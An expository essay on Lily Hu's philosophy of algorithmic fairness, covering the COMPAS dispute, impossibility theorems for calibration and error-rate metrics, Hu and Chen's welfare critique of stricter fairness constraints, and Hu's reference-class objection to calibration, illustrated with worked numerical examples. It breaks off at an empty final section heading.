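# Lily Hu on the limits of statistical fairness metrics

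## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

Lily Hu is a philosopher at Yale University who works on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether predictive algorithms are fair to the people they assess. The announcement of Hu's talk *Equality, Identity, and Causality* lists two 2022 Harvard doctorates, in philosophy and applied mathematics. Courts and banks use predictive algorithms to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, or a borrower to default. Many researchers check such algorithms for fairness by comparing statistics between groups, such as the share of harmless people in each group whom the algorithm labels dangerous. Hu disputes how much these comparisons can show about fairness. In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) argued that meeting a statistical condition does not by itself make a system fair, and Hu examines particular conditions in later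 work.

### Scores, thresholds and metrics

A risk score is an algorithm's estimate of the probability that a person will have some outcome, such as rearrest or default. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold and treat everyone at or above it as high risk. The two possible errors are false positives, who are treated as high risk but do not have the outcome, and false negatives, who have the outcome but are not treated as high risk.

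The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) show that if a false positive is k times as bad as a false negative, a threshold of k/(k + 1) minimizes the expected harm from mistakes. A judge who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would flag everyone at 0.5 or above. A judge who thinks wrongful detention is four times as bad as wrongful release would use a threshold of 0.8.

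A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. A fairness metric is a statistical condition that compares an algorithm's performance across groups. The philosopher Brian Hedden counts eleven of these metrics in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), but most of the debate has been about two of them.

Calibration within groups is a condition on the scores. In every group compared, a share r of the people who receive score r must turn out to have the outcome. In the notation of Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, slightly simplified:

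P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

Here Y = 1 means that the person has the outcome, S is the score and G is the group. Calibration within groups requires that a score of 0.7 correspond to a 70% rate of new arrests among both black and white defendants. Calibration across the whole population is a weaker requirement. Suppose an algorithm gives everyone a score of 0.5, and the outcome occurs in 60% of one group and 40% of another of equal size. The scores are calibrated overall but not within either group. A looser version of calibration within groups drops the final "= r" and requires only that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in each group.

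Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people *without* the outcome, and the false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people *with* it.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) explains the difference between the two metrics. Calibration measures how well a given score predicts the actual outcome, while an error-rate metric measures how likely the score was to be right, given the actual outcome. It seems that a fair algorithm should do well on both.

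### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between the two metrics became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in many parts of the United States use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Race is not one of its inputs. In May 2016 the news site ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which analyzed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and charged that the software was biased against black people.

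The charge rested on error rates. ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as high risk. Long (2020) reports in *Fairness in machine learning* that among defendants with no later arrest, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9%) had a high-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among defendants whom police arrested again, 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk score, compared with 28.0% of black defendants.

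Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and several outside researchers answered that defendants with the same score were rearrested at roughly the same rate whatever their race. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova reanalyzed ProPublica's data on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants and confirmed both sides' findings. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race (in the looser sense, since a score from 1 to 10 is not a probability) and that its error rates differed by race across the whole range of cutoffs. The two sides therefore had little to dispute in the data and disagreed instead about which comparison was the test of fairness.

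In the Broward County data, the base rate of recidivism was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and this difference explains most of what follows. The rates come from arrest records, which Hellman warns will mislead if police are more likely to arrest black offenders than white ones. The mathematics below takes the recorded rates as given, so it cannot separate a real difference in conduct from a difference in policing.

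### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an algorithm gives each person in two groups of 1,000 a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In group A, 500 people score 0.8 and 500 score 0.2. In group B, 100 people score 0.8 and 900 score 0.2. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so 80% of the people who score 0.8 have the outcome, as do 20% of those who score 0.2. A court flags everyone who scores 0.8.

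| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the outcome | 400 | 80 |
| Flagged, without it (false positives) | 100 | 20 |
| Not flagged, with the outcome (false negatives) | 100 | 180 |
| Not flagged, without it | 400 | 720 |
| Base rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 260/1,000 = 26% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 20/740 ≈ 2.7% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 180/260 ≈ 69% |

An innocent member of group A is about seven times as likely to be a false positive as an innocent member of group B, even though the algorithm doesn't use group membership and every score is accurate on average. The gap comes from the make-up of the groups. Half of group A scores 0.8, and a fifth of those people are false positives, which makes 100 mistakes. Only a tenth of group B scores 0.8, which makes 20. Group B also has more innocent people, 740 against 500, so its smaller number of mistakes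 is divided by a larger total. Long explains the COMPAS figures in the same way, since a higher base rate raises the numerator of the false positive rate and lowers the denominator.

Chouldechova gives an equation that shows how tightly these quantities hang together. Write p for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have the outcome:

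FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 80% in both groups. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and about 0.351 × 0.25 × 0.308, or 0.027, for group B. If PPV and the false negative rate were both the same across groups, everything on the right-hand side would match except p/(1 − p), which is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so the false positive rates would have to differ.

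The court could try to close the gap by lowering the threshold for group B. If it also flags 160 of the 900 people who score 0.2, picked at random, it adds 128 false positives and raises the group's false positive rate to 20% (148/740). But the false negative rate falls only to about 57%, and the share of flagged people in group B who have the outcome drops from 80% to 43%. Those 160 people would also face detention at a score for which the court detains nobody in group A.

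### The impossibility results

Several researchers proved at about the same time that this is a general problem. The best-known theorem is by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold, so it compares average scores rather than error rates. "Balance for the negative class" requires that people without the outcome have the same average score in each group, and "balance for the positive class" requires the same for people with the outcome. The example fails both requirements, since people without the outcome average 0.32 in group A and about 0.22 in group B, while people with it average 0.68 and about 0.38.

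According to the theorem, scores can satisfy calibration within groups and both balance conditions only if prediction is perfect, meaning the available data determine with certainty who has the outcome, or if the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. The simplest way to meet them in that case is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which a judge cannot use to distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges who assign probabilities as much as to software.

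Chouldechova proved the corresponding result for yes-or-no classifications, relying mainly on the equation above. A tool with the same PPV in each group (a condition called predictive parity) cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, again unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The equation also allows an exception for an imperfect tool that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in every group. Calibration guarantees predictive parity when the score has only two values, but not when it has more.

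Reich and Vijaykumar found a gap in that last point. The theorems apply when both demands fall on a single output, either the score or the classification. But it is sometimes possible to have calibrated *scores* and equal error rates in the *classifications* that a common threshold produces from them. Suppose better data on group B let the algorithm divide its members into a set of 356 people, of whom 208 have the outcome, and a set of 644, of whom 52 do. The algorithm gives the first set a score of 208/356, about 0.58, and the second a score of 52/644, about 0.08. These scores are calibrated, as are group A's scores of 0.8 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, group B has a false positive rate of 148/740 and a false negative rate of 52/260. Both are 20%, as in group A, although the base rates are still 50% in group A and 26% in group B.

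This result is consistent with the theorems. A flagged person now has an 80% chance of the outcome in group A and a 58% chance in group B, so predictive parity no longer holds, and the average scores remain unbalanced. The approach works only if, in each group, people above the threshold have the outcome at least as often as the threshold indicates and people below it have the outcome less often, so the same scores would not work for a judge whose threshold is 0.8. The data must also be informative enough, and equalising error rates generally makes the classifications somewhat less accurate. But Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Long therefore overstates the case by saying that a calibrated score with one threshold for all *must* give the higher false positive rate to the group with the higher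 base rate, even if it did so in Broward County.

Others have tried to avoid the conflict by weakening calibration. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) required only that each group's average score track its base rate, and proved that even this conflicts with equalized odds outside trivial cases. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) found a different weakening, called Spanning, that does not conflict with equalized odds.

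### The usual responses

Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one condition over another. Some readers concluded that fair prediction is impossible. Green and Hu objected in 2018 that the proofs rule out only "the perfect balance of three specific group-based statistical measures". They argued that this means there are no easy answers, but does not show that right answers don't exist.

Most of the literature has tried to find the right metric. One camp defends calibration. Hedden argues that, of the eleven metrics, only calibration may be necessary for fairness, and Long argues that equal false positive rates do not track fairness at all. A second camp defends metrics based on error rates. Hellman treats unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, and David Gray Grant defends equalized odds as a requirement of fairness. A third response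 is to choose a metric by context, and Reich and Vijaykumar expect priorities to vary from one application to the next.

All three treat the question as one of choosing a metric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces this habit to the COMPAS case, which led many scholars to assume that some mathematical formula or other must be important to assessing fairness. Hinsch (2026) continues the search for such a formula in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, arguing that the procedural side of computational fairness rests on a single formal criterion. Fleisher is a partial exception. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, he blames the field's troubles on a misunderstanding of what kind of thing these criteria are.

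## Whether a stricter fairness metric makes anyone better off

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) is mainly about who benefits when a decision-maker adopts a fairness metric, and it discusses the impossibility results only briefly. Hu and the computer scientist Yiling Chen accept that no solution can satisfy every metric at once. They add that minimizing a classifier's errors under a fairness condition offers "little guidance on its own" for choosing the condition. Because notions of fairness depend on context and on background moral views, they are not surprised that researchers disagree about the right definition, and they write that "there is no objective winner". The 2020 conference version has the same focus and keeps the first remark but leaves out the second.

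Hu was already thinking along these lines in 2018, when Dharmaraj and Pan interviewed Hu for *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Lily Hu*, a profile from a Harvard center that studies the internet and society. Hu told them that "There's no such thing as just a technical solution." Hu described algorithms as "resource distribution mechanisms" and wanted to know which political philosophies they put into practice when people call them fair. For example, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick believed that some procedures are fair simply because free individuals agree to them, and Hu saw the same idea in the claim that Facebook users consent to losing their privacy when they log on. Computer scientists who rely on that idea have taken a position in political philosophy, whether or not they meant to.

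### Predictions as allocations

Hu and Chen treat a prediction as the allocation of a good. A bank that predicts repayment grants a loan, and an employer that predicts good performance offers a job. Welfare economists often study such allocations by imagining a planner with a limited supply of the good, who hands it out so as to maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

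Here uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is the weight society gives it. Equal weights produce Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian view. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person produces the view economists associate with John Rawls.

We can also start from an allocation and calculate the weights that would make it the best one. Hu and Chen prove that such weights exist for the output of any classifier that minimizes a loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), developing an idea from their 2018 paper *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*. If the good is divisible, a person's weight must be inversely proportional to what that person would gain from a little more of it. For example, if a little more credit would help Ann four times as much as Bob, and the planner still sees no reason to move any credit from Bob to Ann, the planner must be counting Bob's welfare four times as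 heavily as Ann's. A bank lends as if it had such weights even if it has never thought about distribution.

This inference is weaker for yes-or-no decisions. With a fixed number of loans, an allocation is optimal if every recipient's weight times gain is at least as large as every non-recipient's, and many sets of weights meet that condition. So a list of approved loans doesn't show exactly whose welfare the bank favors. Hu and Chen moved this material to an appendix in 2020, and their main result doesn't depend on it.

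### How both groups can lose

The main result is about a tolerance, ε, which limits how far the groups may differ on the chosen metric. The decision-maker looks for the classifier with the smallest loss among those whose gap is at most ε, and a smaller ε counts as "fairer". Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a positive decision. They then examine how both groups and the decision-maker fare as ε shrinks.

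Tightening a fairness limit can never reduce the decision-maker's loss, because every classifier that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one. The effect on the groups is less obvious. In an invented example, a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 30 high scorers, 30 medium and 40 low, and group B has 30 high, 10 medium and 60 low. In both groups, 90% of high scorers, 70% of medium scorers and 20% of low scorers would repay. The bank earns 1 on each repaid loan, loses 1 on each default, and must use the same cutoff for everyone.

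| Bank approves | Group A | Group B | Gap | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 48 |
| High and medium scorers | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 64 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 4 |

Without a limit on the gap, the bank approves high and medium scorers. If a regulator limits the gap to 15 points, the bank's most profitable option is to approve only high scorers. The gap disappears, but 30 people in group A and 10 in group B lose their loans, nobody gains one, and the bank's profit falls by a quarter. Tightening the limit to 10 points would make the rule sound fairer without changing any decisions.

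The Pareto principle, a standard requirement in welfare economics, is that if everyone is at least as well off under one option as under another, the first should be ranked at least as high. According to Hu and Chen's Theorem 2, a decision-maker who *always* prefers the outcomes under a smaller ε violates this principle. The regulator in the example would be such a decision-maker. A single case is enough to prove the theorem, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

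### The model and the Adult data

Hu and Chen work out the details for a linear soft-margin support vector machine (SVM). This standard classifier draws a straight boundary through the data and penalizes points that fall on the wrong side of it or too close to it. Limits on the decisions themselves are usually hard to optimize, so Hu and Chen use a proxy constraint from earlier work by Zafar and colleagues:

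| (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(θᵀxᵢ + b) | ≤ ε

The group label zᵢ is 0 or 1, z̄ is its average, and θᵀxᵢ + b measures how far person i is from the boundary, and on which side. The constraint therefore limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary. A slightly smaller ε moves the boundary slightly. If nobody crosses it, every decision stays the same. If one person crosses from approval to rejection, that person's group is worse off, the other group gains nothing, and the decision-maker's loss rises.

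Hu and Chen tested this on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They imagined a lender using the prediction to grant credit, so a prediction of high income counted as a positive decision. The constraint had no effect above an ε of about 0.175. Below that, tightening it tended to raise the share of women who got positive decisions and lower the share of men, as supporters would hope. But neither share moved steadily in one direction, and sometimes both fell. Hu and Chen suggest that a practitioner who puts welfare first might prefer an ε of about 0.045 to a stricter one of about 0.015.

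There are two reasons to be careful with these curves. First, SVM training assigns each person a number, and Hu and Chen's algorithm counts everyone whose number is at its maximum as misclassified. Some of those people are on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, which Hu and Chen note in their appendix "need not correspond to a classification error". The curves may therefore differ from the true shares of positive decisions. Second, the constraint is only a proxy, and a smaller covariance does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions. Hu and Chen answer that many other proxies in the literature would behave the same way. That is a fair reply about proxies, but it doesn't settle what happens under the metrics themselves. The loan example avoids both problems because it counts actual approvals. But neither that example nor a single dataset can show how often stricter fairness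 leaves people worse off, so Hu and Chen go further than their evidence when they call the frequency "troublesome".

### Whose welfare, and is a loan always good?

Hu and Chen define the Pareto principle in terms of individuals, but the Adult curves compare group averages. A group's average can fall while some of its members gain. Between an ε of 0.045 and one of 0.015, many people's decisions may have switched in each direction, and those who gained would not agree that the looser setting was better. The formal proof avoids this difficulty because it uses steps in which only one person's decision changes, for the worse. But only one group loses at each step, so both groups are worse off only after several steps. In the loan example nobody gains, so the Pareto principle applies to individuals as well as to groups.

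A bigger problem is the assumption that a positive decision always helps. Hu and Chen state this assumption in the 2020 version and say that one could relax it. By their measure, the best row in the loan table is the last, where the bank approves everyone and each group's welfare is 100%. But 80% of the low scorers would default. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, model what happens to such borrowers. In one of their settings, repayment raises a credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The medium scorers in the example are just above that threshold, but a low scorer would lose an average of 105 points.

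Whether *both* groups lose also depends on the bank having a single cutoff. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when a decision-maker can set separate cutoffs for each group, putting more weight on fairness never lowers the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate. With separate cutoffs, the bank in the example could meet a 10-point limit by turning down ten of group A's medium scorers without changing its decisions for group B, for a profit of 60. However, Valdrighi and colleagues note that the law may restrict group-specific cutoffs in areas such as lending, so both groups could still lose in practice.

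### The levelling-down objection

Even with separate cutoffs, ten people in group A lose their loans and nobody in group B is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. The levelling-down objection is that equality can't be valuable in itself if we can increase it just by making some people worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the objection to fairness metrics in general. A developer can close a gap by improving results for the worse-off group or by degrading them for the better-off group, and a metric that measures only the gap scores both the same. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because researchers ended up treating equality as the only value without arguing for it. The harm is clearest in medicine, since making a cancer test miss more cases in one group does nothing for patients in another. Mittelstadt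 and colleagues would instead require a minimum level of performance for every group, which pushes developers to improve the worst results.

Egalitarians commonly reply that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. Someone who holds this view can accept Theorem 2 and still call the tighter classifier fairer, while agreeing that nobody should use it. Relative position can also affect welfare directly. When groups A and B are bidding for the same houses, group B might be better off if it loses 10 loans and group A loses 30.

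Hu and Chen leave room for such views. In 2019 they granted that a utilitarian calculation leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. In the 2020 version they went further, writing that the gap between groups is sometimes objectionable in itself, and that narrowing it can then matter more than raising the disadvantaged group's absolute welfare. They object to people who tighten a metric with no such reason in mind, and who may harm disadvantaged groups "for no reason but to satisfy a given fairness metric". The result is therefore a much bigger problem for those who defend stricter metrics as a reliable way to help disadvantaged groups than for those who think equality matters for its own sake.

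### Later welfare-based work

In 2019 Hu and Chen proposed that researchers in algorithmic fairness learn from welfare economics, which is openly concerned with what policies ought to be. By 2020 they had added that welfare economics should not be the field's main resource, and Hu later turned to social theory. But other researchers have continued to judge fairness metrics by their effects on welfare.

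Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use a welfare function with an adjustable parameter, α. At α = 0, a planner maximizes total utility. At α = 1, the planner maximizes the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, so the same benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. As α grows, the worst-off person comes to matter most. In one scenario, the planner selects 60% of the population, and members of the disadvantaged group tend to gain somewhat less from selection. Equal selection rates are optimal at an α of about 0.83. At α = 1, a widely used standard, the planner would select a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group, so equal rates would give the disadvantaged group too little. In another scenario, selection harms a third of the disadvantaged group, as when people lose their homes after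 failing to repay a mortgage. If the planner must select 80% of the population, no value of α makes equal rates optimal. These results depend on utilities that Chen and colleagues chose for illustration, and a real planner would have to estimate them.

Some recent results are closer to Hu and Chen's. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), requiring predictive parity in COMPAS lowers the best threshold for non-white defendants, so a court would detain more of them. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) describes levelling down in environmental policy, where a policy that minimized disparity gave a low-poverty group less benefit than it could have had. Giving that group at least what it got from a welfare-maximizing policy with a 20% budget, while keeping the policy fair, required a budget of at least 30%. Limited data can add to such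 harms, and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that the resulting welfare losses can be markedly uneven across groups.

Valdrighi and colleagues point out that all of this could change once decisions affect the people they are about. They simulated 500,000 loan applicants using US credit data, and let each loan or rejection change the applicant's later score. They first defined fairness as keeping the rejection rate of the worse-off group low. When repaying a loan raised an applicant's score by 75 points, for every fairness weight below about 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) there was a fairer policy that was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and strictly better for one of them. At that weight, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same. The lender loses little by accepting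 applicants just below its original cutoff, and those who repay return as safer customers.

When fairness meant closing the gap, however, the lender did best by ignoring fairness, because closing the gap raised the cutoff for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population. In a setting where defaults lowered scores and repayments never raised them, a lender that cared only about accuracy did better as Black applicants became less likely to repay, because more of its later rejections were then correct.

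## Whether calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone

Calibration within groups is a condition on scores, unlike the metrics in the welfare argument, which compare decisions between groups. In Hu's view, it has kept an advantage over other proposed requirements of fairness. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (preprint December 2024, *Philosophical Studies* 2025), Hu challenged the usual reason for valuing it, which Hu calls the Same Meaning picture. According to this picture, calibration within groups makes a score mean the same thing whatever a person's group, so a judge can take each score at face value and compare one defendant's score with another's.

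### The case for calibration

Defenders and critics of calibration both describe it as making a score mean the same thing for every group. Hedden wants a score to have "the same evidential value" for members of every group. Without calibration, Hedden argues, we would have to assign different probabilities to people with the same score because of their group, which seems to treat them differently in virtue of their membership. Hellman accepts that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group, but thinks this bears on what to believe, not on what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful finding of liability. Hellman therefore doubts that treatment is fair just because scores mean the same thing for each group.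 Hu doubts that calibration gives scores the same meaning in the first place.

Hedden's main argument uses an imaginary population. Each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the coin's label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

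| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible use of the coins, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet it violates all of Hedden's eleven metrics except calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal.

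This is a strong argument against the other ten metrics as requirements, since a single fair algorithm that violates a metric shows that fairness doesn't require it. It gives calibration much less support. Hedden admits that the case contains no positive argument for calibration, the only metric it doesn't rule out, and relies on calibration's intuitive appeal instead. Calibration can't fail in this case because each person's label gives their exact chance, so nothing else about them could improve the prediction, but real defendants have no such label.

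### What Emily's score means

Hu's example is an algorithm that gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% chance of the outcome, to people in eight groups of equal size.

| Race | Age | Sex | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | Male | 80% |
| Black | 35 | Female | 80% |
| Black | 20 | Male | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 60% |
| White | 35 | Male | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 60% |
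| White | 20 | Male | 90% |
| White | 20 | Female | 70% |

The four rows for black people average 80%, as do the four for white people, the four for 35-year-olds and the four for 20-year-olds, so the scores are calibrated by race and by age. They are not calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of the men have the outcome and 67.5% of the women do.

Emily is white, 20 and female. Her 8 means 80% if we think of her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, 65% if we think of her as a white woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. It is also unclear whether her 8 means the same as the 8 of Jamal, a 35-year-old black man, because the two scores mean the same when we group people by race or by age but not when we group them by sex.

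A person belongs to many groups in which the outcome has different frequencies, and it is unclear which frequency gives that person's probability. This is the reference class problem, which goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn and to Hans Reichenbach, who named it. To get from "80% of white people who score 8 have the outcome" to "Emily's probability is 80%", we have to assume that white people are the right reference class for Emily. Hu objects that supporters of the Same Meaning picture make this assumption without defending it. Adding "on average" doesn't help, because we still have to choose which group to average over.

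Calibration by race determines what each score means only if race is the right reference class for every person scored, so that no further fact about anyone should change our estimate. If Emily has a disability, for example, that fact would have to be irrelevant. Hu thinks this very unlikely.

A natural answer is to use the narrowest group, which puts Emily at 70%. Reichenbach suggested something similar, but Hu regards it as a partial heuristic at best. One difficulty is that narrow groups can have too little data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts an old example about a rodeo that some people entered without paying. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. His chance of having paid is 90% based on the records for scouts and 67% based on those for Canadians, and there are no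 records of other Canadian scouts to use instead.

Hu adds that the Same Meaning picture would fail even if the problem were solved. Someone with a general method for finding the right reference class could look up Emily's probability directly and wouldn't need calibration. So calibration can reassure only people who know that the calibrated groups include the right reference classes but have no method for finding those classes.

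A judge could plausibly have the mixture of knowledge and ignorance that Hu describes. A developer with all the data might find the right groups, check calibration within them, and tell a judge who sees only the scores that those scores are safe to compare. But the developer would still have to find the right groups for everyone, so the main objection stands.

### Fairness to groups

A defender of calibration could fall back on the claim that women's scores, taken together, mean the same as men's. Hu replies that the algorithm scores individuals, and that there is no such thing as a "woman score" beyond the scores of particular women. We can average those scores, but Hu finds it "cold comfort" to Emily that the average white person with her score has the same probability as the average black person with it.

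Hu also has an ethical worry about treating people as average members of their groups. The average woman may be a poor guide to the women who are worst off. Hu considers this a central lesson of intersectionality theory, which studies how categories such as race and sex combine.

Hedden's position is more ambitious because it concerns unfairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership. Hu replies that this also assumes a reference class. If a bank acts on Emily's score alone, the statistics don't show whether it is treating her as a woman, as a white woman or as a 20-year-old. Sometimes we can tell, for instance when an algorithm uses sex as an input or performs badly for a minority because it learned mostly from the majority. But we learn this from facts about the algorithm and society, not from the metric. Hedden's own definition supports Hu here, because he suggests that treatment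 is "in virtue of" a trait only if the trait causes or explains it, and a difference in rates doesn't establish a cause.

Hu extends the objection to base rate tracking, a metric Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022. The metric requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for every group. In an example from Stewart and colleagues, everyone in a group with a base rate of 2/3 scores 5/6, and everyone in a group with a base rate of 1/3 scores 1/2. Both groups' scores are too high by 1/6, so they satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. Eva defends the metric by arguing that it would be unfair to treat white loan applicants as much safer than black applicants if the two groups default at about the same rate. Hu shares this intuition about two applicants who really are equally risky, but base rates by race show that two particular applicants are equally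 risky only if race is the right reference class for both. If Eva's claim is only about groups, Hu thinks the metric matters much less.

Another objection to Eva, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that fairness sometimes requires ignoring differences in risk. For example, airports screen everyone's bags, even though some passengers are more likely to carry forbidden items.

Hu partly blames such mistakes on the examples philosophers use. Hedden's people belong to one of two rooms, so nobody can ask which group matters. One of Eva's examples has two features:

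| Driver | Credit | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Good | 3/80 | 1/20 |
| Young | Bad | 3/80 | 1/10 |
| Old | Good | 1/40 | 1/20 |
| Old | Bad | 1/20 | 1/10 |

Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because its errors cancel out. Each age group has an average score of 3/40 and an accident rate of 3/80. Hu disagrees because credit doesn't help predict accidents among young drivers, yet those with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit. She suspects that we overlook this because the table contains so little other data for the algorithm to use, whereas a real insurer would have plenty.

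After the reply to Hedden, it is surprising that Hu calls the treatment of young drivers an unfairness "identifiable via statistical facts alone". Hu notes that the complaint concerns a failure of calibration within age groups. If so, a failure of calibration can sometimes reveal unfairness, even if calibration can't guarantee that scores mean the same thing. Hu doesn't mean to undercut calibration altogether, and says that people who use it as a diagnostic to help find other kinds of unfairness may well go on doing so. Hu doesn't reject simple examples in general either, since the table with Emily in it is one. Hu still believes that averages and base rates bear on how to treat people fairly, and that the work of reconciling them with the view of a person as an individual is unfinished.

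### Does an algorithm have to be perfect?

Hu seems to have drawn few direct replies so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents Hu's argument alongside Hedden's without choosing between them. According to the encyclopedia, Hu's reason is that only a perfectly accurate algorithm could be calibrated for every group people belong to. Hu does say this, and it can be proved by defining, for any imperfect algorithm, a group that contains only the people it gets wrong. In Emily's row, for example, 30 of every 100 people don't have the outcome. In a group made up of those 30, the rate is zero, although they all score 8.

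Stewart (2022) had already proved the general result in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, and showed that allowing a small margin of error barely helps. If scores can be off by at most 0.05 in every possible group, everyone with the outcome must score at least 0.95 and everyone without it at most 0.05.

However, nobody can pick out those 30 people until the outcomes are known. A judge can use only groups that the available data define, and for such groups the claim is false. Suppose we replace the 8s in Hu's table with each row's own rate, so that Emily scores 0.7. The new scores are calibrated by race, age, sex and every combination of the three, but the algorithm is far from perfect, since it still can't tell which 30 people in Emily's row will not have the outcome. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm can satisfy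 the strongest form of calibration, in which each score equals the probability of the outcome given the person's recorded features, and still make mistakes. Hedden's coin algorithm also satisfies it and makes mistakes.

Hu's argument still holds after the correction, because it doesn't need such a strong premise. Elsewhere in the paper, Hu says only that it is "not impossible" for an algorithm to be calibrated within the right groups, and that presuming that it is borders on wishful thinking. This weaker claim is enough to undermine any attempt to infer what Emily's score means from calibration by race. The choice of features also remains open. If the file also recorded Emily's job, her row would divide again, and scores calibrated for the new groups might put her at 0.5 instead of 0.7.

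### What race adds once the score is known

Even if calibration doesn't fix what Emily's score means, it may support the weaker claim that group membership provides no further information about the outcome once the score is known. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), this holds if the score is perfectly calibrated for each group. If scores are not calibrated by race, a decision-maker who can see people's race has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently.

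The weaker claim is true of Hu's table, but only for a judge who knows just the score and the person's race. Among women who score 8, 70% of black women and 65% of white women have the outcome. Among men who score 8, 90% of black men and 95% of white men do. So a judge who also knows a defendant's sex learns something from race, even though the scores are calibrated by race, and again has an incentive to take race into account.

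Calibrating by sex as well might not remove the problem. Stewart gives an example with six people in which the scores are calibrated by race and by sex separately. Four of the six score 0.5: a black man and a white woman, who both have the outcome, and a black woman and a white man, who do not. Knowing only the race or only the sex of these four doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both determines it in every case. The weaker claim therefore holds for exactly the groups someone has checked, and we can conclude little from it about a judge who knows more.

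### Checking many groups at once

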